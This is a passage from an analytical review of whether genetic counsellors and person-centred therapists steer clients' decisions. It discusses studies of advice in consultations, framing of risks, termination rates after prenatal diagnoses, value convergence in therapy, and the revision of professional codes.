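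Chinese doctors gave a different reason for being directive. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, studied a two-day course in Shanghai in which 59 trainees practiced on physicians who played the patients. Participants wanted guidance when they imagined themselves as patients, but were reluctant to give it as professionals. One said that ideal counseling would contain no suggestions, but that doctors in real clinics sometimes told patients "Better not to do so" because families of disabled children got so little support. The doctor is probably right that poor support makes a family's life harder, but a nondirective counselor could tell the family this and let them decide how much it mattered.

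In one of the role-plays, a trainee met a Muslim woman whose fetus had Wolf-Hirschhorn syndrome, a rare and serious chromosome disorder. He assumed her religion ruled out abortion, which he said eased his stress, so he gave her the diagnosis, some general information and comfort. The physician who played the woman had wanted more detail and some discussion of her beliefs. The trainee gave no advice, but he chose what to tell her based on a guess about her decision. If he had guessed wrong, she would have left without the facts she needed to decide differently.

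### A count of advice in 131 consultations

The largest early comparison of what counselors say with what they do came from Britain. Michie, Bron and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, collected three kinds of evidence about directiveness: the counselors' own reports, the clients' reports, and ratings of 131 transcripts. The raters looked for three kinds of statement by the counselor, which these invented examples illustrate:

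- *Advice*, such as "You should tell your sister about this."
- *Evaluation*, or an expressed view of the client's behavior, thoughts or emotions, such as "That's a sensible way to look at it."
- *Reinforcement*, or selectively encouraging some of the client's behavior, thoughts or emotions, such as following up a woman's interest in a test but passing over her doubts.

On average, a consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluations and 1.7 reinforcing statements. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sessions with more of one kind of statement also tended to have more of the other two.

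None of the 11 counselors described their style as "not at all" directive, and half of the clients who faced a decision felt the counselor had steered them. So all three kinds of evidence suggest that the counseling was sometimes directive. But Michie and colleagues found no association between any two of them. Clients whose counselors gave more advice were no more likely to report feeling steered, and counselors who considered themselves more directive weren't rated as more directive.

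One explanation is that the study had too few counselors to detect a link between their self-descriptions and the transcript scores. If each of the 11 rated his or her style once, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.6 to be significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

The absence of a link between the transcripts and the clients' reports is more interesting, because there were many more clients than counselors. The raters' categories were broad, and much of what they counted may not have concerned the client's main decision. In a hypothetical case, a counselor might tell a woman to bring her mother's medical records, take folic acid, call with any questions and talk to her sister. None of these four pieces of advice favors having or refusing amniocentesis. Another counselor might give no advice but look worried whenever a client talks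 about refusing. Raters would score the first counselor as more directive, even though the second counselor's client would have more reason to feel steered.

Reinforcement may also have been more common than 1.7 statements per consultation. Raters who work from transcripts can easily recognize advice, but they can't see a nod or hear warmth in a voice, the signals Rogers's critics thought most important.

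The evaluations are similarly ambiguous. Counselors who had been trained in counseling were more likely to make them, which is odd if the training was meant to prevent directiveness. Perhaps they had learned to make remarks such as "You've coped really well" to distressed clients. Such a remark evaluates the client's behavior, and Rogers might have objected to it as approval, but it doesn't push the client toward a test.

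More directive consultations were longer and raised more social and emotional issues. Their length may partly explain their higher directiveness scores, because a counselor who gives advice every five minutes will give six pieces in half an hour and twelve in an hour without being any more insistent. But length can't explain why the more directive counselors also followed up fewer of their clients' concerns, since longer sessions should have given them more chances to do so.

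Michie and colleagues found no association between any measure of directiveness and clients' anxiety, their satisfaction with the information, or whether the consultation met their expectations. Hinde, who reported on the study for *Times Higher Education*, quotes a spokesman for the team who said that total nondirectiveness "is probably impossible and possibly undesirable." The spokesman added that even clients who knew the counselor had an opinion did not feel pressured in their decisions.

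That is reassuring about how clients felt, but a woman can follow her counselor's advice and feel satisfied even if she would have decided differently alone. Michie and her colleagues did not compare directiveness with the decisions clients made. Their counts therefore show that the counselors did not behave neutrally, at least by a strict definition, but not whether the counseling influenced what clients decided.

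Counselors were more likely to give advice to clients of lower socioeconomic status and to clients they judged to be very concerned. Some of these clients may have asked for advice. But some counselors also seem to adjust how directive they are to how capable they think a client is. In *'It's a nightmare'* (Eichinger, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), an interview study about consent to genome sequencing in children, a German geneticist admitted to being more directive with people who seemed "very simple," because leaving everything to them would mean abandoning them. The motive is kind, but counselors may then make most of the decisions for the people least likely to argue with them. This approach also relies on the geneticist's impression of someone's intelligence, perhaps formed in less than an hour and through a language barrier.

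### Leaning without advice

Smaller studies have examined how counselors depart from neutrality, without relying on a count. *The standard of neutrality during genetic counseling* (1997), by Florence van Zuuren and colleagues, reports that most counselors clearly tried to be neutral, but some went beyond the client's reason for coming, hinted at their own opinions, ignored the client's objections or told the client what to do. A count of advice would reliably include only the last. Ignoring an objection may influence a client more than disagreeing with it, because the client learns that the subject is unwelcome but gets no argument to answer.

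In a 2001 study of recorded prenatal sessions, Judith Benkendorf and her colleagues found that counselors often used hints, hedges and phrases such as "some people" to avoid telling clients what to do. This indirect speech was polite and helped the relationship, but the researchers thought counselors were confusing it with nondirectiveness, which means not pushing clients toward a decision. "Have you decided yet, or do you want more time?" is direct but doesn't favor any decision, whereas "Some people in your situation would be quite nervous about waiting" is indirect but does favor one. The indirect remark is also harder to challenge, because the counselor hasn't openly claimed anything.

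Pearce (2004), in *Medical Work or Counselling Work?*, a British thesis, compared interviews with genetic counselors and clients with recordings of consultations. In interviews, the counselors presented themselves as loyal to Rogers's philosophy but also described responsibilities that conflicted with it. The recordings sometimes contradicted their accounts. Pearce concluded that the work was mainly medical, that clients wanted it that way, and that it was unfair to expect counselors to perform medical tasks under the rules of psychotherapy. She interviewed fewer clients than she had hoped, so her evidence about what clients want is limited. But her conclusion would help explain Michie's figures, because a professional whose job includes explaining tests, risks and medical follow-up will probably give some advice in almost every session.

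### One consultation about a second amniocentesis

Scott, Watermeyer and Wessels (2023), in *A balancing act*, analyzed a single video-recorded consultation in Cape Town almost line by line. The client, a 43-year-old health professional, was 20 weeks pregnant and had ended an earlier pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. Her age alone gave her a 1 in 50 chance of another affected pregnancy, so she had accepted amniocentesis, but the laboratory couldn't get a result from the sample. A detailed scan had since found nothing unusual. The counselor had to explain that the chance was now about 1 in 5,000 and find out whether she wanted to repeat the amniocentesis.

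The counselor called the new risk "very very very small" and asked the client how that made her feel. The client said she felt more positive. "You seem like a very positive person," the counselor replied, and then asked whether she still wanted another amniocentesis or would rather leave it. The client said she wanted it. The counselor repeated her answer with a rising tone, as if surprised, and the client said yes again. The client explained that she was worried about the baby's growth and wanted to rule out a genetic problem, since the first test had failed. The counselor asked again whether she wanted it, and she said yes.

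The counselor then reminded her that the risk was now "very very low." After three seconds of silence, the counselor asked whether this changed anything in her mind. She said no. The counselor asked whether she still thought her chances were high, and she said she didn't. The counselor then began to talk about the risk of miscarriage.

None of this was advice, and the counselor had a good reason for each step. The client's risk had fallen a hundredfold since she first agreed to the test, so it made sense to check that she understood, and counselors have to explain the risk of miscarriage before a woman consents. But the client had already decided, given a reason and confirmed her decision. Scott and colleagues argue that the repeated questions showed which decision the counselor preferred. That seems right, since it's hard to imagine the counselor asking so many times if the client had declined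 the test.

The counselor also treated the two risks differently in the published excerpts. The chance of miscarriage was 1 in 500, ten times the 1 in 5,000 chance of Down syndrome but still only 0.2 percent. The counselor kept calling the risk of Down syndrome very small, but asked the client to imagine how she and her partner would feel if she were the one in 500 who miscarried. The counselor could equally have asked how they would feel if their baby were the one in 5,000 with Down syndrome. She described only the miscarriage vividly, and a vivid description can make a rare event feel likely.

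The numbers themselves could not determine what the client should do. Let *V* be how much it would be worth to her to find out that the fetus was affected, *R* how much relief a normal result would give her, and *M* how bad a miscarriage would be, all measured on the same scale. Since a normal result is almost certain, the test is worthwhile for her, roughly, if

*V* / 5,000 + *R* > *M* / 500.

If relief counts for nothing, the test is justified only if finding out about an affected fetus matters more than ten times as much to the client as avoiding a miscarriage. Probably few people would say it does. But if relief is worth more than one five-hundredth as much as avoiding a miscarriage, it justifies the test by itself. A woman who has been through a diagnosis of Down syndrome might well value reassurance that much. By repeating "very," the counselor implied that the comparison of risks settled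 the matter, although the decision depended on the client's own values.

Later in the consultation, the client asked what the counselor would do "if you were in my shoes." The counselor replied that it was difficult to say because she wasn't in the client's shoes, and that it was unfair that the client had to make such decisions, then added, "I think you can make this decision." The client laughed as the counselor began this answer and said nothing for two seconds after it ended. The counselor asked what the client thought was best, then what her partner thought, then whether he was meant to help her decide. A silence of up to three seconds followed each question.

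The counselor made her preference fairly plain and held back only when the client asked her to state it. Under the usual rule, that refusal was the most nondirective moment in the consultation. An honest answer might have been "I probably wouldn't repeat it, because the miscarriage risk worries me more, but I haven't been through what you have." The client could then have said whether the miscarriage worried her more too, instead of having to respond to an opinion that the counselor would not admit to having.

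Conversation analysis, the main method Scott and colleagues used, is good for noticing details like these but can leave their meaning uncertain. They interpret the counselor's brief replies of "Ja," the Afrikaans for "yes," as signs that she did not accept the client's reasoning. But the client had asked whether the laboratory would check only for Down syndrome again, and "yes" also answers that question. Likewise, they treat the silences as signs of disagreement or disappointment, but some may just have been pauses for thought, and nobody asked the client what she had been thinking.

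In the end, the client had the second amniocentesis approved. The counselor gave no explicit advice but obviously leaned against it for much of the consultation, which may have made the client less sure of her decision but apparently didn't change it. One consultation can't show how often this happens, particularly since the client knew more about medicine than most patients at public clinics in South Africa. Someone without her training or her experience of an earlier diagnosis might have given in after the second or third question.

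### Answering "What would you do?"

Counselors disagree about whether they should answer this question. When Chańska and Grunt-Mejer asked their Polish geneticists to define nondirectiveness, 10 of the 31 who replied included not giving their own opinion or saying what they would do in the patient's position. Four of the eight men did not consider it directive to answer the question, compared with four of the 27 women. With so few men, two of them could have changed that result considerably by answering differently.

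*Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* cites reports from midwives and obstetricians that they departed from nondirectiveness at least partly because patients asked for more direction. A client who asks for an opinion has a stronger claim to one than a client who hasn't asked, but she doesn't always want to follow it. She may be checking whether her own choice would shock the doctor, or hoping for permission to stop thinking about the decision.

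When asked for advice, some of the German and Swiss geneticists offered several perspectives and stressed how personal the decision was. The geneticist who objected to "locking arms" would give an opinion and explain its limits, but said that doing this properly took about five minutes, which nobody paid for. This is a practical reason counselors might refuse, since a refusal takes a few seconds and complies with the rule, while a brief opinion without an explanation could easily sound like an instruction.

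Another common way to avoid giving a personal opinion is to tell the client what other people do. In the 2023 study, a German geneticist described most people as helpless when they had only a list of options, and suggested telling them that most others in their situation "would probably choose this path." The client may find this harder to resist than a personal opinion, because she can dismiss one doctor's preference as a matter of taste but may assume that the majority is right. If the counselor is guessing what most people do, the counselor may also be presenting a personal preference as a fact about them. Even an accurate figure can sustain itself, because more couples will have the test if they hear that most people do.

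A counselor who tells a client what other people chose could at least give a real figure, describe the people it refers to and explain why some of them chose differently. If the counselor says, "Most of the couples I've seen had the test, usually because they wanted time to prepare, but several didn't because of the miscarriage risk," the client learns some of their reasons and can compare them with her own.

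One interviewee, a geneticist, told parents his or her opinion immediately, without being asked. The geneticist said that most parents would think they had detected an opinion even if there was none, and that stating it openly made it possible to put it in context. This might have helped the woman in Cape Town, who had already picked up the counselor's view without being told it. But for a client who hasn't begun to form a view, hearing an opinion at the start could shape everything that follows. The surveys and recordings don't show which approach is better. A researcher could find out by randomly assigning clients to sessions in which the counselor volunteers an opinion, gives it only on request, or declines to give it. The researcher would then compare what the clients decided and whether they could still explain the reasons against their decision.

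## Outcomes: do clients' decisions and values move toward the helper's?

Counseling can be directive and still leave the client's decision unchanged, as it apparently did in Cape Town. A doctor might also change a couple's decision without offering advice, by calmly telling them true but discouraging facts about a diagnosis. Medical records can show what clients decided, but researchers also need a good comparison group to judge whether counseling affected those decisions, and few studies have one.

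### Diagnoses that divide parents

Much of the research on decisions concerns sex chromosome conditions, because their effects are often mild and parents differ in how they respond. Most people have two sex chromosomes, XX or XY. Boys with Klinefelter syndrome have an extra X. As men they are usually tall and infertile, but have no severe impairment of intelligence or behavior. Girls with XXX and boys with XYY are often tall and usually have no other signs. Turner syndrome, in which a girl has only one X, varies more and can involve serious malformations. Parents often learn of these conditions by accident, from a test for Down syndrome, so they may never have heard of the condition they are deciding about.

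Mansfield, Hopfer and Marteau (1999), in *Termination rates after prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome, spina bifida, anencephaly*, combined 20 papers published between 1980 and 1998. Women ended 92 percent of pregnancies after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, 72 percent after Turner syndrome and 58 percent after Klinefelter syndrome. The figures for Klinefelter syndrome differed greatly from place to place. These are the five series with more than ten cases:

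| Country and year of publication | Pregnancies ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1989 | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| United States, 1989 | 34 of 75 | 45% |
| England and Finland, 1987 | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Denmark, 1984 | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Germany, 1984 | 23 of 25 | 92% |

Most of these series are small, so chance may explain some of the spread, but it can hardly explain the gap between the German series and the American one reported by Arthur Robinson, Bruce Bender and Mary Linden. Still, the rates alone don't show that German doctors pushed parents toward abortion. In Marteau's comparison ten years later, German geneticists leaned toward advising against it.

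Mansfield and colleagues point out that a high abortion rate after diagnosis could reflect either pressure from doctors or careful counseling before the test. Suppose 100 women are carrying fetuses with Down syndrome. If they knew, 60 would end the pregnancy and 40 would continue it. If all 100 have the test, 60 percent of the diagnosed pregnancies end in abortion. If a counselor first helps them think about what they would do with the result, 30 of the 40 might decline the test. The rate would then rise to 60 out of 70, or 86 percent, although no woman had changed her mind about abortion. This effect matters less for Klinefelter syndrome, since few women have the test with that condition in mind.

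### Couples who saw a geneticist

A better way to look for influence is to compare couples who received the same kind of diagnosis but saw different professionals. Holmes-Siedle, Ryynanen and Lindenbaum (1987), in *Parental decisions regarding termination of pregnancy following prenatal detection of sex chromosome abnormality*, did this with 40 pregnancies from Oxford, England, and Kuopio, Finland. The parents ended 25 of the pregnancies, and were more likely to do so when an obstetrician had counseled them after the diagnosis. This difference would make sense if obstetricians are more directive or know less about these conditions. Marteau's survey had shown that the professions counsel differently.

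But parents were also more likely to end the pregnancy if they lived in Finland, were younger or had few children. All of those whose ultrasound scan had found something abnormal ended it. A woman with an abnormal scan may well hear about it from an obstetrician, and she has a reason to end the pregnancy whoever tells her. With only 40 cases, the researchers could not separate these explanations. They also had no systematic record of the parents' religious and ethical views, which probably mattered a great deal.

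An, Choi and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Parental Decisions Based on Sex Chromosome Abnormalities Detected Prenatally*, had a larger sample and removed some of these problems. They reviewed ten years of records from a hospital in Seoul and left out fetuses with obvious malformations, as well as those with Turner syndrome in every cell. Obstetricians counseled all 84 remaining couples and recommended that they also see a geneticist. These were the decisions of the couples who did and did not go:

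| | Continued | Ended the pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a geneticist (63 couples) | 39 (62%) | 24 (38%) |
| Did not (21 couples) | 4 (19%) | 17 (81%) |

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, and differences in diagnosis between the two groups don't explain it. Eighteen of the couples who didn't see a geneticist had one of the five most common diagnoses in the study, and two of the 18 continued. About 11 would have continued if they had done so at the same rate as counseled couples with the same diagnoses.

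The couples chose whether to go for counseling, so the table above could arise even if counseling had no effect. Suppose all 84 couples had made up their minds before anyone mentioned a geneticist, 43 to continue the pregnancy and 41 to end it, and none of them later changed their decision. If 39 of the 43 went for counseling, perhaps to learn how to raise the child, and 24 of the 41 also went, the result would be exactly the same table. It is plausible that 91 percent of couples who wanted the baby would go, compared with 59 percent of couples who didn't.

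Other results from the same hospital suggest that the couples' own wishes mattered. Fifteen of the 20 couples who had conceived through fertility treatment continued the pregnancy, compared with 28 of the 64 who had conceived naturally. The share of couples who continued also rose over time, from 47 percent in 2001–2004 to 59 percent in 2008–2010. If later couples were also more likely to see a geneticist, part of the apparent effect of counseling could be due to changing attitudes or more encouraging information about how these children develop.

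An and colleagues nevertheless attribute the hospital's fairly low abortion rate partly to counseling, and they treat the higher rate of continuation as a sign that counseling helped. That is an odd measure for a nondirective service, since counseling may help a couple just as much if they end the pregnancy after careful thought. If counseling did lower the abortion rate, that also goes against Clarke's argument that prenatal services tacitly recommend abortion. Geneticists at the hospital generally told families that people with these conditions look normal and have normal intelligence, though perhaps a slightly lower IQ than their siblings. This might well have changed the minds of parents who had feared a severe disability, in which case the geneticists steered them by correcting a mistake.

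Genetic counseling is not always associated with continuing the pregnancy. In *Parental decisions following the prenatal diagnosis of sex chromosome abnormalities*, Hamamy and Dahoun (2004) reviewed the records of 61 families in Geneva who had all received genetic counseling, and 72 percent of them ended the pregnancy. Comparing this rate with Seoul's would be unfair, partly because the Korean rate was lowered by leaving out the most severe form of Turner syndrome. Couples who already had several children were more likely to continue in the English and Finnish series, but less likely to in Geneva.

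A later systematic review of 19 studies published between 1987 and 2011 found directive counseling among the factors linked to ending a pregnancy, but not among those linked to continuing it. Both lists included the professional's expertise in genetics, the diagnosis, the parents' age, the week of pregnancy and the number of children. The review shows which patterns recur across studies, but if couples chose their own counselors in most of them, it has the same weakness as the Korean study. The more recent *Evaluating pregnancy termination rates for fetal chromosome and single gene disorders* found that the father's race and ethnicity predicted the decision, as did the diagnosis and how far along the pregnancy was. A fair comparison would have to account for these factors too.

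### What parents heard first

Parents may have formed an opinion before they meet a geneticist. *What parents are told after prenatal diagnosis of a sex chromosome abnormality* (2001), by Lenore Abramsky and her colleagues, examined how parents in Britain received these diagnoses. According to a summary by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, Abramsky said that the problems tended to center on the first phone call telling parents that something might be wrong. She said that how parents learned of the diagnosis, what they were told and what was implied were all "haphazard." One couple ended a pregnancy affected by Klinefelter syndrome without seeing a geneticist. Even if a genetics session were perfectly balanced, a recording of it would not show any influence of that phone call. Comparing couples who had and hadn't attended a session would not show it either.

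Three of the four researchers then looked for a link between what professionals said and what parents decided (Hall, Abramsky and Marteau, 2003, *Health professionals' reports of information given to parents following the prenatal diagnosis*). They telephoned the professionals who had given parents the news in 23 pregnancies and coded each statement the professionals remembered making as positive, neutral or negative. Parents ended six of the pregnancies. The professionals reported giving those parents more negative information than they gave the others, but about the same amount of positive and neutral information.

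This reflects a counselor's conduct more closely than a comparison of job titles does, and it suggests that a counselor could steer clients by adding discouraging facts, even without leaving out any encouraging ones. But a professional who describes Turner syndrome honestly has more bad news to give than one who describes XXX. Worried parents who are already inclined to end the pregnancy may also ask about everything that could go wrong, and so hear more negative information. And a professional who knows that the parents chose abortion may remember the conversation as bleaker than it was.

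Hall and colleagues recommend recording consultations and following parents' decisions afterward. Recordings would remove the reliance on memory, but they wouldn't solve the problem of worried parents asking more questions. To solve that, a clinic would have to assign parents to doctors by a method unrelated to the parents, such as drawing lots or using its rota. If the doctor on duty when the laboratory result arrives makes the call, Dr. A's couples should resemble Dr. B's. If there were enough couples, and Dr. A's ended 70 percent of their pregnancies while Dr. B's ended 40 percent, the doctors would be the likely cause of the difference.

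Getting enough couples would be difficult. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent, researchers would need nearly 400 couples in each group. The hospital in Seoul diagnosed 130 sex chromosome conditions in ten years, so filling both groups there would take about 60 years. An effect as large as the raw difference there, 43 percentage points, could be detected with a few dozen couples. A single hospital could therefore rule out enormous effects fairly quickly, but finding the moderate effects that seem more plausible would take many hospitals working together.

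### A 1 in 4 risk or a 3 in 4 chance

Experiments on wording are much easier to run, because a researcher can give the same number to two groups in different words. When both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, the 1 in 4 risk in each pregnancy is also a 3 in 4 chance of a child without the disease. The two statements are equivalent, but the first directs attention to illness and the second to health. If the couple want three children, a counselor could also truthfully say that there is a 58 percent chance at least one will be affected, since

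1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 0.58.

Someone who hears only this figure learns that disease in the family is more likely than not, while someone who hears only "3 in 4" learns that each child will probably be fine. Both statements are true, and a rater would not count either as advice.

In *Effect of Framing on the Perception of Genetic Recurrence Risks* (1989), Shoshana Shiloh and Michal Sagi found that the way a recurrence risk was presented could change how people perceived it. A recurrence risk is the chance that a couple who have had one affected child will have another. Perception is only part of a decision, though, because a couple may see the risk as high and still want a child, or see it as low and still want testing.

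Barbara McNeil and colleagues measured choices in another part of medicine. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), they asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of every 100 patients live through surgery, and others that 10 of every 100 die during it or soon after. Each group also read figures for later years, stated in the same terms. When the figures described survival, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent when they described death. Doctors were about as susceptible as patients. This suggests that a counselor who habitually thinks in terms of risk could be swayed by her own wording and pass the effect on without knowing it.

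These experiments are better evidence that wording affects decisions than any of the hospital records are that counselors do, because participants did not choose which version they read. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* draws on this kind of research when it lists unintended framing as one reason to doubt that counseling can be nondirective. But the people in McNeil's experiment read a short description and made a hypothetical choice. A pregnant woman can ask questions, go home and look things up, and her counselor may have described the risk both ways.

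Parents may also simplify the number, however it is worded. Abby Lippman-Hand and F. C. Fraser, the geneticist whose session Wolff and Jung criticized, reported in 1979 that parents often reduced a recurrence risk to two possibilities, that it will happen or it won't. Such a couple may care more about what life with an affected child would be like than about whether the counselor said "1 in 4" or "3 in 4." The effect of wording on real decisions could therefore be much smaller than 26 percentage points. A counselor can reduce it further by giving the figure both ways and asking the couple to explain it back, although she still has to say one version first.

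### Do patients take on their therapists' values?

Unlike a single decision about a pregnancy, psychotherapy can last years and touch on how a person thinks people ought to live. When a client's values move toward the therapist's during therapy, psychologists call it value convergence. Bandura would have needed evidence of it to support his claim that patients end up converted to their therapists' beliefs.

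The classic study is *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955) by the American psychologist David Rosenthal, not the Rosenthal who studied experimenters' expectations. He tested 12 patients' moral values before and after therapy, with items about sex, aggression and authority, and gave their therapists the same test. Patients rated most improved tended to move toward their own therapist's values, while those who had not improved tended to move away.

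Rosenthal found that improvement and movement toward the therapist's values went together, not that therapy moved everyone closer. Some patients moved closer and others further away, so the group as a whole may hardly have moved. The study also had very few people, and a study this small that finds a link is likely to overstate it.

The most worrying explanation is that therapists influence their patients' morals. If a therapist becomes a little warmer each time a patient expresses a more relaxed view of sex, the patient might gradually adopt that view. Truax's findings make such selective warmth plausible, though they concern other kinds of statement. Changing a patient's morals would be a more serious departure from nondirectiveness than shifting the topics of an hour's conversation, because the change would affect the patient's life outside therapy.

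A second possibility is that patients who recover come to resemble ordinary people, and therapists are mostly ordinary people in this respect. Suppose a woman believes it is always wrong to be angry with one's parents. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most accepting of anger, she starts at 2 and finishes at 5. Her therapist is at 7, so she has moved three points closer to him. But she has also moved three points closer to any other therapist at 7, including those she has never met. Her own therapist's values can explain only how much more she moves toward him than toward other therapists.

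Joan Welkowitz, Jacob Cohen and Donald Ortmeyer found in *Value System Similarity* (1967) that patients' values were closer to their own therapist's than to those of other therapists, and that therapists tended to give better ratings to patients whose values were closer to theirs. This is evidence that shared culture isn't the whole explanation, since the therapists presumably all belonged to much the same culture. But it doesn't show that patients' values moved toward their therapists', because some pairs could have been close from the start. A religious patient may look for a religious therapist, and a clinic may assign patients to the therapists it expects them to get along with.

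The ratings of improvement are also open to doubt, because a therapist who thinks his own values are healthy will naturally see a patient who comes to share them as healthier. He might count it as progress when a patient stops feeling guilty about sex before marriage, while the patient's minister would consider it a decline. Convergence would then be correlated with rated improvement even if patients felt no better.

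Timothy Kelly's 1990 review, *The Role of Values in Psychotherapy*, gives this explanation some support. He found that the link between convergence and improvement appeared mainly when therapists rated the improvement. Kelly and Hans Strupp then studied 36 patient-therapist pairs in *Patient and Therapist Values in Psychotherapy* (1992). They used psychologist Milton Rokeach's survey, which asks people to rank values such as freedom, honesty and salvation. Patients who had moved toward their therapist's values got better ratings from the therapist, but not from themselves or from an independent clinician.

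If convergence made patients better, or resulted from their getting better, other raters should have seen some sign of it. The contrast between their ratings and the therapists' suggests that therapists rated patients as more improved partly because the patients had come to agree with them. With only 36 pairs, though, the study could have missed a modest link between convergence and the other ratings. Biased ratings would also explain only why convergence goes with improvement, not why some patients' values moved toward their therapists'.

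Some overlap between values and recovery is also unavoidable. If a man seeks help because he feels worthless whenever he disagrees with his boss, getting better largely means becoming less deferential to authority, a topic on Rosenthal's test. Most therapists would welcome the change and already hold the view he moves toward. Convergence on salvation or how to vote would be stronger evidence of influence, because nobody needs to agree with a therapist about those to recover from depression.

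Assigning patients to therapists by lot would settle much of this. Suppose one therapist is at 3 on the scale for anger and another is at 7, and their patients start out the same on average. If the first therapist's patients finish at 4.5 and the second's at 5.5, the patients have taken on

(5.5 − 4.5) / (7 − 3) = 1/4

of the difference between their therapists, and no one's opinion about who improved enters into it. This comparison would still miss anything that therapists have in common. If nearly all of them were at 7, therapy could move every patient toward 7 and the therapists' results would look identical. To detect that, researchers would also need people who were waiting for therapy and had not yet begun, and would have to measure whether their values moved as well.

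## How the two professions changed their standards

Both professions reconsidered their standards without waiting for such experiments. Many genetic counselors came to think that some clients should get a recommendation, and leading American counselors stopped treating nondirectiveness as central to their work. Person-centered therapists never agreed on a revision, and they still dispute whether a therapist may direct how a client works on a problem if the client decides what to say about it.

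### Sharing the decision

In 2000, Elwyn and colleagues argued that nondirectiveness suited much of genetic counseling but left no proper place for some kinds of advice. They called advice to protect the client's own health a *clinical recommendation*. For example, people with Marfan syndrome risk a tear in the aorta, so a geneticist has good reason to urge regular checks. An *ethical recommendation* is meant to benefit someone else, such as when a counselor urges a man to tell his sister that she may carry the same gene. A strictly nondirective counselor would have to treat telling her and keeping quiet as equally good options.

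Elwyn and colleagues proposed shared decision-making as a complement to nondirectiveness, which would continue wherever it was appropriate. In shared decision-making, the clinician and client exchange information, say what they each think, and agree on a decision for which both take responsibility. For example, a geneticist might recommend a yearly heart scan, hear that the client dreads hospitals, and agree with him on a schedule he will keep. Elwyn and colleagues also criticized studies like Michie's for measuring directiveness without regard to context.

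The geneticist and the client may not reach agreement on equal terms. If the geneticist favors a test and the client doesn't, one of them has to give way, and the client is usually less confident. Agreement doesn't protect the sister either, since she isn't part of the discussion and would lose out if they decided to keep the result private.

Elwyn and colleagues conceded that there was little empirical work on the approach. Researchers have since extensively studied decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that lay out the options and help people work out what matters to them. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies by Dawn Stacey and colleagues found that people who used an aid knew more, judged the risks more accurately and more often chose in line with their own values. But a nondirective counselor could offer the same aids, so these results are weak evidence that clinicians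 should add their own opinions.

### American counselors look for a new center

Rogers's ideas entered American genetic counseling largely through classroom teaching. Joan Marks taught in the first American training program, at Sarah Lawrence College. *Coming Full Circle* (McCarthy Veach, Bartels and LeRoy, 2007) describes how she found in the early 1970s that counselors "studiously avoided" emotional responses and mostly conveyed facts. She added counseling classes and chose Rogers as the most useful guide.

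Three decades later, some of the people who trained genetic counselors wanted to move away from nondirectiveness. Weil, a former program director who had written a textbook on genetic counseling, argued in 2003 that the word "nondirective" survived mainly as a "historic relic." He still wanted counselors to give balanced information and avoid imposing their values, but he proposed that their central aim be to attend to clients' psychological and social circumstances in every part of the work.

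The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC), the American professional body, held a workshop on nondirectiveness that year. *The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) reports that participants argued for and against keeping the principle central. Some described how hard it had been to adapt their training to the realities of the job. Some supported adhering to the principle more or less closely depending on the family's needs and values, the clinical circumstances and the goals of the counseling. People who attend such a workshop probably have stronger views on nondirectiveness than most counselors, so this is better evidence of where the debate was heading than of what the profession believed.

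A task force of the society then wrote a new definition, which Resta, Bowles Biesecker and colleagues (2006) published in *A new definition of genetic counseling*. It describes helping people understand and adapt to the medical, psychological and family implications of genetic contributions to disease. One of its three parts is counseling "to promote informed choices." The 1975 definition had made the family the judge of what was appropriate. The newer definition emphasizes what the client knows, so a choice can be informed even if the client has heard a strong recommendation.

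McCarthy Veach and colleagues tried to describe what had replaced the old model. In November 2005, they brought together 23 directors or representatives of 20 of the 30 accredited training programs in North America. The participants agreed on five basic beliefs:

- Genetic information is key.
- The relationship between counselor and patient is integral to the work.
- Counselors must support the patient's autonomy.
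- Patients are resilient.
- Patients' emotions make a difference.

The *reciprocal-engagement model* builds on these. The counselor is the expert on genetics and the patient is the expert on his own life, and they work out together what the information means. The counselor asks herself what the patient already knows, what he thinks and feels about the information, how he might use it, and how her own values and experiences are affecting the session. McCarthy Veach and colleagues wrote that the idea of "total nondirectiveness" had been discredited, but they kept much of what Rogers taught, including empathy, positive regard and the belief that the patient knows best.

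Under the model, counselors should give patients the most pertinent information, not everything they know. This is realistic, but counselors must then decide what is pertinent, and even in a good relationship, a patient can't discuss an option she has never heard of. McCarthy Veach and colleagues themselves cite a 1994 survey by Matloff in which half of the 122 counselors did not tell prenatal patients about every option.

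The conference was also a poor way to find out what counselors do. The organizers asked participants to describe actual practice, but sometimes had to steer them back from discussing what practice should be. The participants were mainly educators, and recordings had already shown that counselors' accounts of their own work could be wrong. McCarthy Veach and colleagues acknowledged that practitioners might have a different view and that the model still needed empirical validation.

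### Codes of ethics and the law

Professional codes now tend to focus on preventing coercion. Under NSGC's *Code of Ethics*, counselors should enable clients to make informed decisions "free of coercion" by giving them the necessary facts and explaining the alternatives and likely consequences. Counselors whose own values might interfere should refer the client to someone else. According to NSGC's *National Society of Genetic Counselors Code of Ethics* (2018), members adopted a revised code in April 2017, the fourth revision since 1992. In Britain, the *Code of Ethics* (2021) of the Association of Genetic Nurses and Counsellors (AGNC) calls for "informed independent decisions, free from coercion." The European Society of Human Genetics (ESHG) has a code which adds that clients have the right to decide according to their own beliefs and values.

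A counselor can follow these clauses and still steer her clients. She could calmly say "I'd have the test" to every woman who asks without coercing anyone. The wording is closer to Kessler's later definition, which allowed advice without pressure, than to Rogers's ban on advice. The American rule about referral addresses the counselor's aim, but it depends on her noticing that her values are a problem.

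Swiss and German laws are more demanding, but they require nondirective counseling only for prenatal, presymptomatic and family-planning tests. Eichinger and colleagues explain that when a test is meant to diagnose a patient who already has symptoms, doctors must offer genetic counseling but the patient can decline it. The Swiss rule is in Article 21 of the federal act on human genetic testing, in the version that came into force in December 2022.

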